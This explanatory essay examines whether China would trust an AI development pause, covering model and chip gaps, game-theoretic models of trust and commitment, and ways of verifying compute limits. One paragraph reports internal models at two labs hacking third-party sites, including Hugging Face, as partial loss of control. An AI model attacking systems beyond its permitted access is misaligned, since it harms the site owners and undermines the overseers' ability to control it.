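# Whether a rival state would trust an AI pause, and whether fear of losing power would restrain it

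## The pause, the race and the claims about China's motives

An AI pause is a deliberate halt or slowing in the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies build such models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba in China. Advocates of a pause think these companies are making their systems more capable faster than anyone is learning to control them. The most common objection is that China would not pause. "We can't pause," the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026, during a month of public calls to slow down. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the think tank Center for American Progress, quotes this remark and also gives a version of the usual reply, that the Chinese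 Communist Party might want to discuss slowing down in order to stay in power.

### Superintelligence, loss of control and open weights

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most competent humans at most cognitive work. The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short, because AI systems that do AI research could build successors that are better at it. Repeating this loop is known as an intelligence explosion. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas change nothing until they have gone through procurement and production. A lead of a few months would stay small if the loop is slow but could become permanent if it is fast, and some writers think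 the first state to build superintelligence could then take over the world.

Officials in Washington also use the word more loosely. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency, announced a rule on "super intelligence (SI) chips", meaning current advanced AI processors (BIS, 2026).

Loss of control means that humans can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked third-party sites. The companies paused training on their new models and largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards. Helen Toner, who heads a security research centre at Georgetown University, called the attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face the most visceral evidence so far of what losing control could look like. The loss of control was partial, since people regained command of the systems.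 Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab notes that "loss of control" has many different definitions in China, so American and Chinese officials may both warn of it but fear different things.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Chinese officials usually call such models open-source, but specialists use that term more strictly. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves it for releases that also include the training data and code. Few developers release all of these. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the full data recipe. Open weights matter for a pause because nobody can recall them once people have copied them.

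A race is development that each side speeds up because it fears the other will get ahead. Two countries can both move fast for ordinary commercial reasons without racing in this sense. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, contrary to what American politicians assume. They warn that the rival may win a race, that the race may start a war, and that humanity may lose control of the resulting AI.

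### Four kinds of pause

Proposals for a pause differ in who stops and on what terms, and the problem of trust changes with them.

In a unilateral pause, one government or company stops and asks for nothing in return, so the pause can begin without anyone's trust. Beijing might still doubt that American laboratories had really stopped, since their strongest models are often unreleased and training goes on inside private data centres. Even if Beijing believed it, Chinese developers could carry on and catch up, in which case the pause would have failed. The pausing side needs some reason to expect restraint in return, and convincing Beijing that it has stopped doesn't provide one.

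Voluntary pacing requires each company to believe that its competitors will slow down too, and a foreign government to believe that all of them will. Anthropic has said that it wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", and OpenAI's chief scientist has also written in favour of coordinating to slow down, but neither company had begun a formal pause when the Center for American Progress published its report. Even if they did, Beijing would also worry that Washington might order or pay for the same work elsewhere, because a company can only promise to stop its own work.

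A conditional pause takes the form "we will stop if you stop". Bessent's refusal rests on a prediction about China, so in principle a change in Chinese behaviour could change the American answer. But a government risks little by making a conditional offer if it expects the other side never to meet the condition. The rival therefore has to judge whether the offer is sincere as well as whether the promise would hold. Beijing has its own conditions. Before talks planned for September 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post demanding that the United States first prove that its rules bind its own companies. Many observers read the post as official signalling.

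Under a mutual verified halt, both sides agree to stop, and each has some way to check that the other has done so. Neither government has to trust the other's intentions, but each must believe that inspectors would notice a hidden training run soon enough to matter. That is hard to be confident of because, as Rendall and colleagues observe, AI is harder to count than planes and missiles.

China and the West may also disagree about what verification is for. Xiao (2026) writes in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* that Western security thinking treats trust as something that rules and transparency gradually build, while Chinese diplomatic culture more often treats it as something needed at the start. Xiao, deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, does not conclude that cooperation is hopeless, and recommends narrow technical exchanges about accidents and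 misuse to make miscalculation less likely. If this description is right, American negotiators could offer inspections as a substitute for trust to counterparts who think trust must come first.

### Where the two countries stand in late 2026

The United States has the best models, by a margin of months, and a much larger advantage in chips. China has the best open-weight models.

The usual measure of the gap in models is how long ago an American system reached a Chinese system's current score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this measure to the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, using an index that combines many tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives averages for open models against closed ones, with a separate figure for hacking ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), ran its own tests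 on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The news outlet The Information also reported an estimate from inside DeepSeek, which is summarised in *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

| What the estimate compares | Date | Lag behind the frontier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the best public closed models | December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Best Chinese with best US models, by DeepSeek researchers' own reckoning | October 2026 | 3 to 6 months | Parekh |
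| Open-weight with closed models, hacking ability | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight with closed models, average | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro with the frontier | April 2026 | about 8 months | CAISI |

These figures conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different models, dates and abilities. A lag also grows each day until the next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. The gap seems to be wider in hacking than in general ability. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the hacking gap at six to twelve months, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). In July, British and American government testers reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*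 (2026) that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 performed significantly below the most recent models with strong hacking skills.

Chinese state media prefer to measure the gap in performance rather than time. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) reports a gap of around 3 percent, the lowest on record. This is compatible with a lag of several months, since a few points on a test may take months to gain. A more serious limitation is that outside measurements cover only public models. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which are the ones that matter for a pause.

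The gap in chips is much larger. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 6 million. Each of Huawei's flagship chips has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300 and half that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's total output for the year would therefore have roughly one twenty-fifth of the computing power of Nvidia's. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain around four years behind until 2030, mainly because US export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China.

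Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier partly by relying on American technology. They used smuggled Nvidia chips, rented others in data centres abroad, and trained their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. All of these routes have narrowed. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping its licensed AI chips to China. The new BIS rule took effect two days later. The law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres now need a licence to use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, wherever those companies rent it. The rule also requires licences for shipping such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia,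 Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American buyers. Researchers at DeepSeek thought in October that the gap could widen to nine months if distillation became impossible. That figure is an internal guess reported at third hand, but one would expect the gap to widen.

An American lead of three to six months gives both governments grounds for suspicion. If the United States halted for a year and Chinese developers kept working, they could catch up, though perhaps more slowly than the figures suggest, because they would have no newer American models to distil. Beijing would see that a mutual halt preserved the American lead, and that the offer came from the country that had just tightened its chip controls.

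The leading American companies keep their best models closed and sell access to them, while most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights. On 1 September 2026, the top four models on the index that Mozilla used were closed and the next four were open. In Lambert's timeline of important open-weight releases, the entries for 2023 are American and French, and those from February to July 2026 are all Chinese. CAISI (2026) judged that one of these, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out, though behind the US frontier. American companies still release some open-weight models. On 1 December, Amazon published the weights of Ergo, a model about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro by Raschka's measure.

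### Who speaks for China

Statements about AI come from several Chinese bodies, and they do not carry equal weight.

- The Party leadership consists of Xi Jinping, who is general secretary of the Communist Party and president of the state, and the Politburo with its Standing Committee. It sets the line that the ministries follow.
- The foreign ministry presents China's position to other governments and answers reporters' questions about American proposals.
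- The commerce ministry handles trade policy, including China's own export controls.
- The Ministry of State Security is the civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence service, and also issues public warnings about risks from technology.
- The Cyberspace Administration polices online content and vets generative AI services before companies offer them to the public.
- *Qiushi* is the Party's theory journal, which prints leaders' speeches and essays on doctrine.

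### The four claims

The argument over whether China would accept or exploit a pause depends on four claims. People often conflate the last three, although they are based on different fears.

1. A rival would not trust a pause. It would take the offer for a trick, or expect it to lapse, and keep going.
2. Fear of superintelligence would stop the rival's rulers from racing. A system more capable than any human could displace any government, the Communist Party included, a point that Elon Musk says he made to officials in Beijing.
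3. Concern for domestic power would slow them. Rulers who worry about regime security, meaning their own survival in power as distinct from the safety of the country, would restrain AI that citizens might use to spread banned ideas or organise opposition.
4. Hostility to open-source AI would do the same. A government that censors information would not tolerate powerful models that anyone can download and alter.

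Claims 3 and 4 could be true and still have little effect on frontier AI development. A government can censor every chatbot its citizens use and still let laboratories train whatever they like. It could also forbid companies to publish weights but let them keep building models in private. The open-source claim is also doubtful because Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models. In a 2026 speech at the launch of the Beijing-sponsored World AI Cooperation Organization, Xi praised openness and also said that AI must stay "always under human control".

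The first two claims can both be true, because China's rulers could fear superintelligence and still distrust an American pause. If their fear would keep them from building it whatever anyone else did, their trust in a pause would hardly matter. But rulers who would stop only if others stopped too need to know what the Americans are doing, and they may keep going despite their fear if they cannot find out. The same holds for an American president, so two governments could each sincerely prefer a world in which nobody builds superintelligence and still both build it.

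Xiao describes the present relationship in similar terms. The two countries agree substantially on some of the risks, including loss of control in military uses of AI, but this has rarely led to cooperation, because each side first asks whether a given step would help the other. Xiao attributes the problem to a lack of confidence that the other side will show restraint, rather than a failure to understand the danger.

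Fear can even make the distrust worse. The Center for American Progress suggests that Beijing probably thinks an uncontrollable model is most likely to come from an American laboratory that rushes out a product under pressure from competitors and investors, and believes it has its own companies under control. This is the think tank's conjecture, not something Chinese leaders have said. If it is correct, the fear gives them a strong reason to want the Americans to slow down and a much weaker one to slow down themselves. If they also believe that the first superintelligence could give its owner command over everyone else, they may fear losing the race to Washington as much as they fear losing control of the model.

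## What it takes for a rival to believe in a pause

A government that fears both superintelligence and its rival needs some idea of what the rival wants. The political scientist Andrew Kydd, quoted in an essay on the website E-International Relations, defines trust as the belief that the other side is "willing to reciprocate cooperation", and mistrust as the belief that it "prefers to exploit one's cooperation". Trust in this sense comes in degrees. Beijing might, for example, think it 30 percent likely that Washington would rather keep a mutual pause than cheat on one.

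A government can trust a rival that is hostile to it. Chinese leaders could believe that an American president wants the Communist Party to fall, and still expect that president to keep a pause because superintelligence looks too dangerous for Americans. Trust also differs from confidence in verification. An inspector can report what a data centre is doing this month, whereas trust concerns what its owner would do with a chance to cheat. A government can trust a rival in Kydd's sense and still check on it, although in everyday speech trusting people often means not checking up on them.

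### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Each government can pause or race, which makes four outcomes. For either government, let the payoffs be:

- R if both pause
- T if it races while the other pauses
- P if both race
- S if it pauses while the other races

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side ranks the outcomes T > R > P > S, where T is racing while the rival pauses, R is both pausing, P is both racing, and S is pausing while the rival races. Each side does better by racing whatever the rival does, so both race, although both would have done better by pausing. In an assurance game, the ranking is R > T > P > S, so each side does best when both pause. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) retells the story by Rousseau that gives this game its other name, the stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well, but if one chases a rabbit,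 the others get nothing. Although every hunter prefers the stag, one who expects another to leave will chase a rabbit too.

People who say that China will never pause often assume a prisoner's dilemma without arguing for it. Some leave a mutual pause out of the outcomes they compare. Jervis found the same omission in a 1903 British army memo about railways near the Persian-Afghan border. Its author compared the outcomes if Britain built a line, if Russia built one and if both did, and favoured building without considering the possibility that neither would.

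In an assurance game, the right choice depends on how likely the rival is to keep the pause. Call this probability p. On average, pausing yields pR + (1 − p)S and racing yields pT + (1 − p)P. Pausing is at least as good when

p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S),

which rearranges to

p ≥ p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

The trust threshold is p*. R − T is what a government loses by racing when its rival would have kept the pause, and P − S is what it loses by pausing while the rival races.

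In an illustrative case, a government values a mutual pause at R = 4, racing while its rival pauses at T = 3, a mutual race at P = 2, and pausing while its rival races at S = 0. It should pause only if it thinks the chance that its rival will pause is above p* = 2 / (1 + 2), or two-thirds. If it is only 60 percent sure, it should race, even though it likes a mutual pause best, because racing yields 2.6 on average and pausing yields 2.4.

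If T rises to 5, it exceeds R, and even a government that is certain its rival will pause gets 5 by racing and only 4 by pausing. The formula then gives a threshold of 2, which is not a possible probability, so no level of trust is enough in a single encounter. Anyone hoping to bring about a pause by building trust therefore has to show first that both governments prefer a mutual pause to getting ahead alone.

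The probability p is also lower than trust in Kydd's sense, because a rival that wants a mutual pause may still race if it doubts the other side. Suppose Washington sees an 80 percent chance that Beijing prefers a mutual pause and, if it does, a 75 percent chance that it trusts Washington enough to risk one. Then p is 60 percent. Two governments can therefore still race even when both want a pause and each is fairly sure that the other does too.

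Each side has its own threshold, and a mutual pause has to meet both. China is behind in models and further behind in chips, so pausing alone would leave it in a very weak position (a low S). But it may also expect to lose a mutual race (a low P). The threshold depends on the difference between S and P, so being behind doesn't necessarily make a government harder to persuade.

Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), finds it far-fetched that two states in a stag hunt would keep failing to cooperate, since they could simply talk. This seems right if each knows what the other prefers. But a government that prefers mutual restraint may not know whether its rival does too, and talking won't settle it, because a rival that meant to cheat would say the same things.

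### Telling safety research from racing

In Jervis's account, the security dilemma arises because many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain needed a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy could also cut off another country's trade. American chip controls pose a similar problem, because Washington can see them as a precaution while Beijing sees them as an attack on its economy. Xiao argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that talk of a race encourages policymakers on both sides to read even precautionary measures as offensive moves.

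The dilemma gets worse when leaders think their own peaceful aims are obvious, because they then take the other side's objections as proof of guilt. In 1949 US Secretary of State Dean Acheson told senators that any nation that thought the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". Governments can also make the opposite mistake. Jervis points out that British leaders in the 1930s were so worried about provoking an insecure Germany that they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

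The dilemma almost disappears if states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A state that builds only forts shows that it isn't planning an invasion, and its neighbours get some warning if it starts to build something else. Diplomats spent much of the interwar period trying to make this distinction. Salvador de Madariaga of Spain thought it hopeless, because a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". The British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, answered that many cases were still clearly one or the other.

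The same goes for safety research, which aims to keep AI systems under control, and capability research, which makes them more powerful. A better emergency shutdown for data centres is defensive and training the largest model yet is not, but much of the work lies between these. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, grew partly out of safety research and helped to make chatbots good enough to sell. To study how a model might hack or deceive, researchers may need to build one that does so well. A laboratory that sets thousands of AI agents to work on safety could switch them to capabilities the next day.

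*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that satellite images can help an adversary estimate a data centre's capacity, but that it is far harder to learn what algorithms are running inside. If a pause exempts safety research, a rival may therefore struggle to tell laboratories doing that research from those secretly breaking the pause. Banning safety research as well would stop work that might eventually make the pause unnecessary.

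Jervis described a world as "doubly dangerous" when attack has the advantage over defence and the two look the same. AI would come close to creating such a world if a short lead could become permanent, since getting ahead would then be the best protection and every large laboratory would look like a threat. If a lead takes years to turn into power, governments have time to wait and see what the other side is doing.

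### The commitment problem

Even if both governments sincerely want the pause and each knows that the other does, they may be unable to bind themselves to keep it. Powell (2006) describes this commitment problem as one in which states under anarchy, with no authority above them, may have no way to commit themselves to an agreement and may also have reasons to break it.

Fearon's version assumes that motives are known and never change. He imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. In many prisoner's dilemmas, players who expect to meet again can keep each other honest by threatening to retaliate, but a gunslinger who has been shot dead can't retaliate. Whether the threat works for an AI pause depends on whether the side that kept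 its word could recover after the other broke the pause.

Fearon gives an exact condition for when no peaceful bargain can hold. Let two states divide something worth 1. State A wins a war with probability p_f if it attacks first and p_s if B does, and war costs them c_A and c_B. A will keep the peace only if its share is at least p_f − c_A. B will keep it only if A's share is at most p_s + c_B. No division satisfies both if

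p_f − p_s > c_A + c_B.

Suppose states A and B are in a dispute, whoever strikes first wins 70 percent of the time, and war costs each side the equivalent of 10 percent of what is at stake. A then insists on at least 60 percent, while B will allow it at most 40 percent, so no division satisfies both. Breaking out of an AI pause has a similar structure, with the dangers of a race in place of the costs of war. The more both governments fear a race, the larger the first-mover advantage a pause can survive. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages had often ruled out every bargain. He thought they more often made other disputes harder to settle.

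Power can also shift while an agreement is in force. Before 1914, Russia might have liked to promise Austria-Hungary that it would not use its growing strength to push harder in the Balkans. But a stronger Russia would have had every reason to push, and Fearon calls such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this argument to superintelligence. It judges it more likely than not that a country which built superintelligence alone would gain a decisive advantage over all others, after which nobody could hold that country to its earlier promises. This is a guess, but even a much smaller chance would make promises to share the benefits hard to believe. The essay suggests that a country might make its promises believable by building an AI system that would refuse to help it dominate other countries. Rivals would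 need some way to confirm that the system would refuse.

Jervis stresses that leaders cannot bind their successors, or even their own future selves. If an American president imposed a pause by executive order, the next one could revoke it once the new term begins on 20 January 2029. A court could also strike the order down if it found that Congress had never granted the power to halt private research. An act of Congress would be harder to undo, but companies could challenge that too. Even a treaty might not last, since presidents have withdrawn from treaties on their own authority, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Chinese leaders could therefore believe a president's promises and still expect the pause to end within a few years.

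No election or independent court is likely to overturn a Chinese promise to pause, but the Party leadership could abandon it without having to persuade a legislature, and foreigners might get little warning.

The temptation to cheat may also grow while everyone keeps the pause. Better algorithms would make a secret training run cheaper, and larger stocks of chips would shorten the time the other side has to react. If T rises from 3 to 3.5 in the worked example, the trust threshold rises from 67 to 80 percent, and if T passes 4, no level of trust is enough.

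### Cheap talk and costly signals

Governments can't solve these problems just by declaring good intentions. Such declarations are cheap talk, meaning that a government can make them as easily when they are false as when they are true. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, Fearon writes, because German leaders knew that Russia had reason to say this even if it was bluffing. A rival could doubt an offer of restraint for the same reason, since Washington would say it wanted a mutual pause whether it planned to keep one or exploit one.

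A costly signal is an act that a state with hostile intentions would be unlikely to take because it would lose too much. How much a rival can learn from the act depends on how much more an insincere government would lose by it than a sincere one. A billion-dollar summit would cost both the same, so Beijing would learn almost nothing from it.

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, shows that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. They are likely to be more willing because, while both kinds of state suffer if the other side cheats, only an untrustworthy state also gives up a chance to cheat by cooperating.

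Jervis recommends breaking a large transaction into small ones, so that neither side loses much if the other defects. In Kydd's theory, however, the first step can be too small, because a hostile state will cooperate on something trivial to set up a bigger betrayal. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this in a laboratory with a two-round game. In the second round, mutual cooperation paid a "benign" player $1 and exploiting a cooperative partner paid $0.67. For a "hostile" player, these two payoffs were reversed. Mutual defection paid everyone $0.33, and cooperating with a defector paid nothing. First-round payoffs were the same amounts multiplied by a factor α. Players knew the probability t that their partner was benign, but not the partner's actual type.

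These payoffs determine how large the first step has to be. A hostile player who fakes cooperation in the first round gives up α/3 dollars whatever the partner does, and has a probability t of gaining two-thirds of a dollar in the second round by exploiting a benign partner. Faking is no longer profitable once α reaches 2t. A benign player who cooperates loses α/3 against a hostile partner, but gains α/3 immediately and two-thirds of a dollar later against a benign one. When t is below one half, cooperating is worth the risk as long as α is no more than 2t / (1 − 2t).

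If t is one-third, the first round can therefore be worth anything from two-thirds of the second to twice as much. If t is one-tenth, the first round must be worth between 20 and 25 percent of the second. Kydd concluded that a suitable first step exists no matter how mistrustful the two sides are. That is true in this game, but the range is very narrow when trust is low, and no government can calculate the stakes of a data-centre inspection to within a few percentage points.

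The experiment involved 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates. As the theory predicts, benign pairs reached cooperation most often when the first-round stakes were intermediate. Benign players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 percent at the highest, so cooperating at higher stakes was better evidence that a player was benign. But players cooperated far less than the theory predicts. When t was one-third, benign pairs ended up in conflict 60 to 80 percent of the time even at intermediate stakes.

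Governments have advisers and months to deliberate, so they might do better than students playing for a dollar. But the students knew the exact payoffs and odds, and saw each other's first moves immediately. Yoder and Haynes designed the experiment as a fairly easy test of the theory, which makes the result more discouraging. They conclude that, contrary to the school known as offensive realism, rational states have no good reason to always assume the worst about each other, but that people may behave roughly that way anyway.

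The narrow technical exchanges that Xiao recommends might prevent an accident from looking like an attack. But they are probably weak evidence of a government's intentions, since one that planned to race could join all of them. Distrust is an obstacle to larger steps. Xiao writes that when distrust is deep, the Chinese side often thinks institutional cooperation on sensitive technology is not worth the risk. Many of the benign students made a similar judgement when trust was low.

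### What AI signals would cost an insincere sender

Halting a training run is easy to do and easy to fake. With a halt as short as those at OpenAI and Anthropic in July, a side that didn't intend to pause would lose a few weeks, or less if it used the chips for other experiments or moved the run elsewhere. Leaving the chips visibly idle for a year would be much more convincing.

Opening data centres to inspectors would be harder for a government that planned to cheat than for an honest one, since it could no longer hide a training run in them. But a government that opened sites with only a tenth of its computing power could still train in secret with the rest. Inspections may also expose commercial and military secrets, which even honest governments want to protect. A good signal would cover nearly all of a country's AI chips while revealing little except whether a large training run was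 under way.

Relaxing chip controls might be the strongest signal the United States could send, because if it secretly planned to keep racing during a pause, it would be helping its main competitor. Relaxing the controls would also make pausing less dangerous for China, which could catch up sooner if the Americans broke their word. Jervis recommends this kind of measure because a state can cooperate more easily when it has less to lose from the other side's cheating. In the worked example, raising China's S from 0 to 1 lowers its threshold from two-thirds to one half.

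China could use the chips to race, and nobody can take them back once they have arrived, so Washington might begin with rented computing power, which it can cut off. Chinese officials might also doubt that the concession had anything to do with restraint, since Nvidia would like to sell them chips whether or not anyone pauses.

China could declare all its advanced chips, including smuggled ones. If it were planning a secret training run, it would lose its hidden stock by doing so. Even if it had no such plan, the declaration would expose its suppliers to American prosecutors, so it would probably want an amnesty first.

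Even a plain announcement of a pause might be credible if markets reacted to it. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance*, an article in the British Journal of Political Science, shows how a leader's statement can become credible if companies under intense competition make expensive changes because they expect cooperation. If an American president announced a pause and investors responded by cancelling data centres and chip orders, a president who secretly planned to race would have damaged the industry the plan depended on. If investors kept building, Beijing would have good reason to doubt the announcement.

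### Whether a state has preferences

All these arguments treat a state as one person with one ranking of outcomes. But the president, Congress, the armed forces and the AI companies each have their own ranking, and these may not combine into a consistent one. For example, three equally strong factions might have to choose between keeping a pause, cheating in secret and racing openly. The doves rank the options in that order. The schemers prefer cheating, then racing openly, then the pause. The hawks prefer racing openly, then the pause, then cheating. Majorities then favour the pause over cheating, cheating over open racing, and open racing over the pause. The country has no overall preference among the three, and what it does may depend on the order in which the options come up.

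Fearon defends treating states as unified and rational by arguing that nobody can say how much domestic politics matters without first working out what such a state would do. This is a reasonable research strategy, but a government deciding whether to pause needs to know how likely the rival state's actual officials and companies are, taken together, to keep the pause.

Personal trust between leaders is only part of what a rival needs to believe in a pause. *The Dark Matter of World Politics* (Ku and Mitzen, 2022) notes that much recent scholarship concerns this kind of trust, and proposes that confidence in the international system matters as well. Xi and an American president could trust each other and have confidence in the system, yet still worry about whether companies in the other's country would obey the pause.

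If each of China's four leading developers had a 90 percent chance of complying with a pause, and their decisions were independent, the chance that all four would comply would be about 66 percent, just below the two-thirds threshold in the worked example. But their decisions would not be independent, because all four companies answer to the same government, and the real figure would depend mostly on how firmly Beijing enforced the pause. CCTV's post in September suggests that Beijing has a similar worry about American companies.

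## How far verification can replace trust

Beijing could check whether American companies were obeying a pause if its inspectors could visit them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that good enough monitoring would make trust unnecessary, because each side would catch cheating at once and respond, whatever the other's intentions. A state can make its arming observable by letting the other side in, yet states have seldom agreed to limit their weapons.

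### Why states refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors learn too much. An inspector who visits a military base to confirm that it holds no banned weapons also learns how to attack it. A workable deal has to reveal enough to expose cheating without leaving the inspected state much weaker. Sometimes no level of inspection can do both, so the two sides arm even though a deal would have left both better off.

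In their model, one state can arm and another watches it. In each period the first state can pay a cost k for a chance λ of acquiring new weapons, and the second has a chance τ of noticing the attempt before it succeeds. Ignoring the small discount for waiting one period, a deal without inspectors can hold only if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]G ≥ λH − k,

where G is what the two states together save by not racing, and H is how much better off the first state is with the weapons than after punishment for cheating. Suppose λ is 0.1, k is 0.5, G is 5 and H is 20. Cheating is then worth 1.5, and the deal holds only if τ is at least 22 percent. If spies would notice only 15 percent of attempts, the two states need inspectors to make up the difference. But inspectors may also make the first state easier to defeat, and the second may then gain more by tearing up the deal and using what it has learned.

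Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the 1991 Gulf War. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because it expected the United States to use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had something to hide. Other governments could therefore never be sure that Iraq's weapons programmes had ended, and this uncertainty contributed to the 2003 war. The case counts against the idea that fear of losing power will make a government easier to restrain, because such a government might want a pause and still refuse the inspections that would make one believable.

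Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed the weaknesses of its forces, while France insisted on them to be sure that Germany stayed weaker. The most successful agreement of the period limited only battleships and other capital ships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could watch from outside.

### Where AI falls among dual-use technologies

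Some technologies make this trade-off much worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares twenty-four technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Inspectors must look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and they will see more beyond what they are checking when the technology is widely used.

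Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because the same plant can make fuel for a reactor or a bomb. But nuclear technology has few other uses, so inspectors learn little about a country's other strengths, and many states have accepted intrusive visits. Warships are widely used but easy to recognise, so governments can rely on intelligence. Technologies that are widely used and whose civilian and military versions are hard to tell apart fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone". It contains cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and, since about 1970, space technology. The one arms control agreement they found there, the Biological Weapons Convention, has major verification problems. Washington and Moscow failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to agree on limits for anti-satellite weapons, partly because a spacecraft that can dock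 with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it.

AI in general belongs in the dead zone because the same model can find flaws in a bank's software or an enemy's, and inspectors in a large data centre could see its owner's algorithms, its customers' data and perhaps military work. A ban on very large training runs would be narrower and more like nuclear control, since such runs need thousands of specialised chips. The resemblance would be closer if governments kept frontier training and military computing in separate buildings.

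Missiles show that such a separation can matter. In 1964, Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites. Moscow rejected the inspections needed to tell them apart, and talks on freezing missile numbers failed. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in silos and the space rockets were on well-known launch pads. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on their first limits.

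### What each kind of check can show

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides verification into three tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared computing is what its owner claims and complies with the rules, that no undeclared work is running in known data centres, and that nobody is hiding data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

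Chip tracking comes first, since the other checks depend on knowing where the chips are. Each government would declare its stock, and inspectors would count it and follow new chips from the factory. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a registry with a unique identity for each chip, a record of each transfer and random audits. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A registry cannot show what a chip is doing, and it misses undeclared chips. China's stock includes smuggled Nvidia chips, and American inspectors would need access to the factories that make Huawei's chips. Counting could start as soon as governments let inspectors in. Chips that prove their location remotely would make some visits unnecessary,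 but they need better protection against tampering.

Inspectors inside a data centre can also install cameras to make sure that no chips leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that such access can often substitute for technical tools that don't exist yet. It is possible now, but it creates the sharpest conflict between transparency and security. Cameras also can't show whether the chips are being used for a forbidden training run or for ordinary service to customers.

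For that, inspectors have to monitor workloads. The owner keeps a log of how it used each chip, and inspectors rerun a sample of the logged work in a secure facility that both governments trust. If the confirmed work leaves too few chip-hours for a large training run, the site passes. Taps on the network between chips, or sensors that measure power use, could help show that the log is complete. Another approach is to group chips, perhaps 128 at a time, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones outside. The groups could still send text to customers but could not efficiently work together on a large training run.

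Most of this technology is unfinished. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that most methods would need years of research, although engineers could probably design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in less than two years. Audits of companies are closer to being ready. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations the same kind of access as its own risk teams. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose audited reports of how companies use their computing power. They judge that their basic method would not withstand serious attempts to evade it, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. A state would have more ways to cheat than a company.

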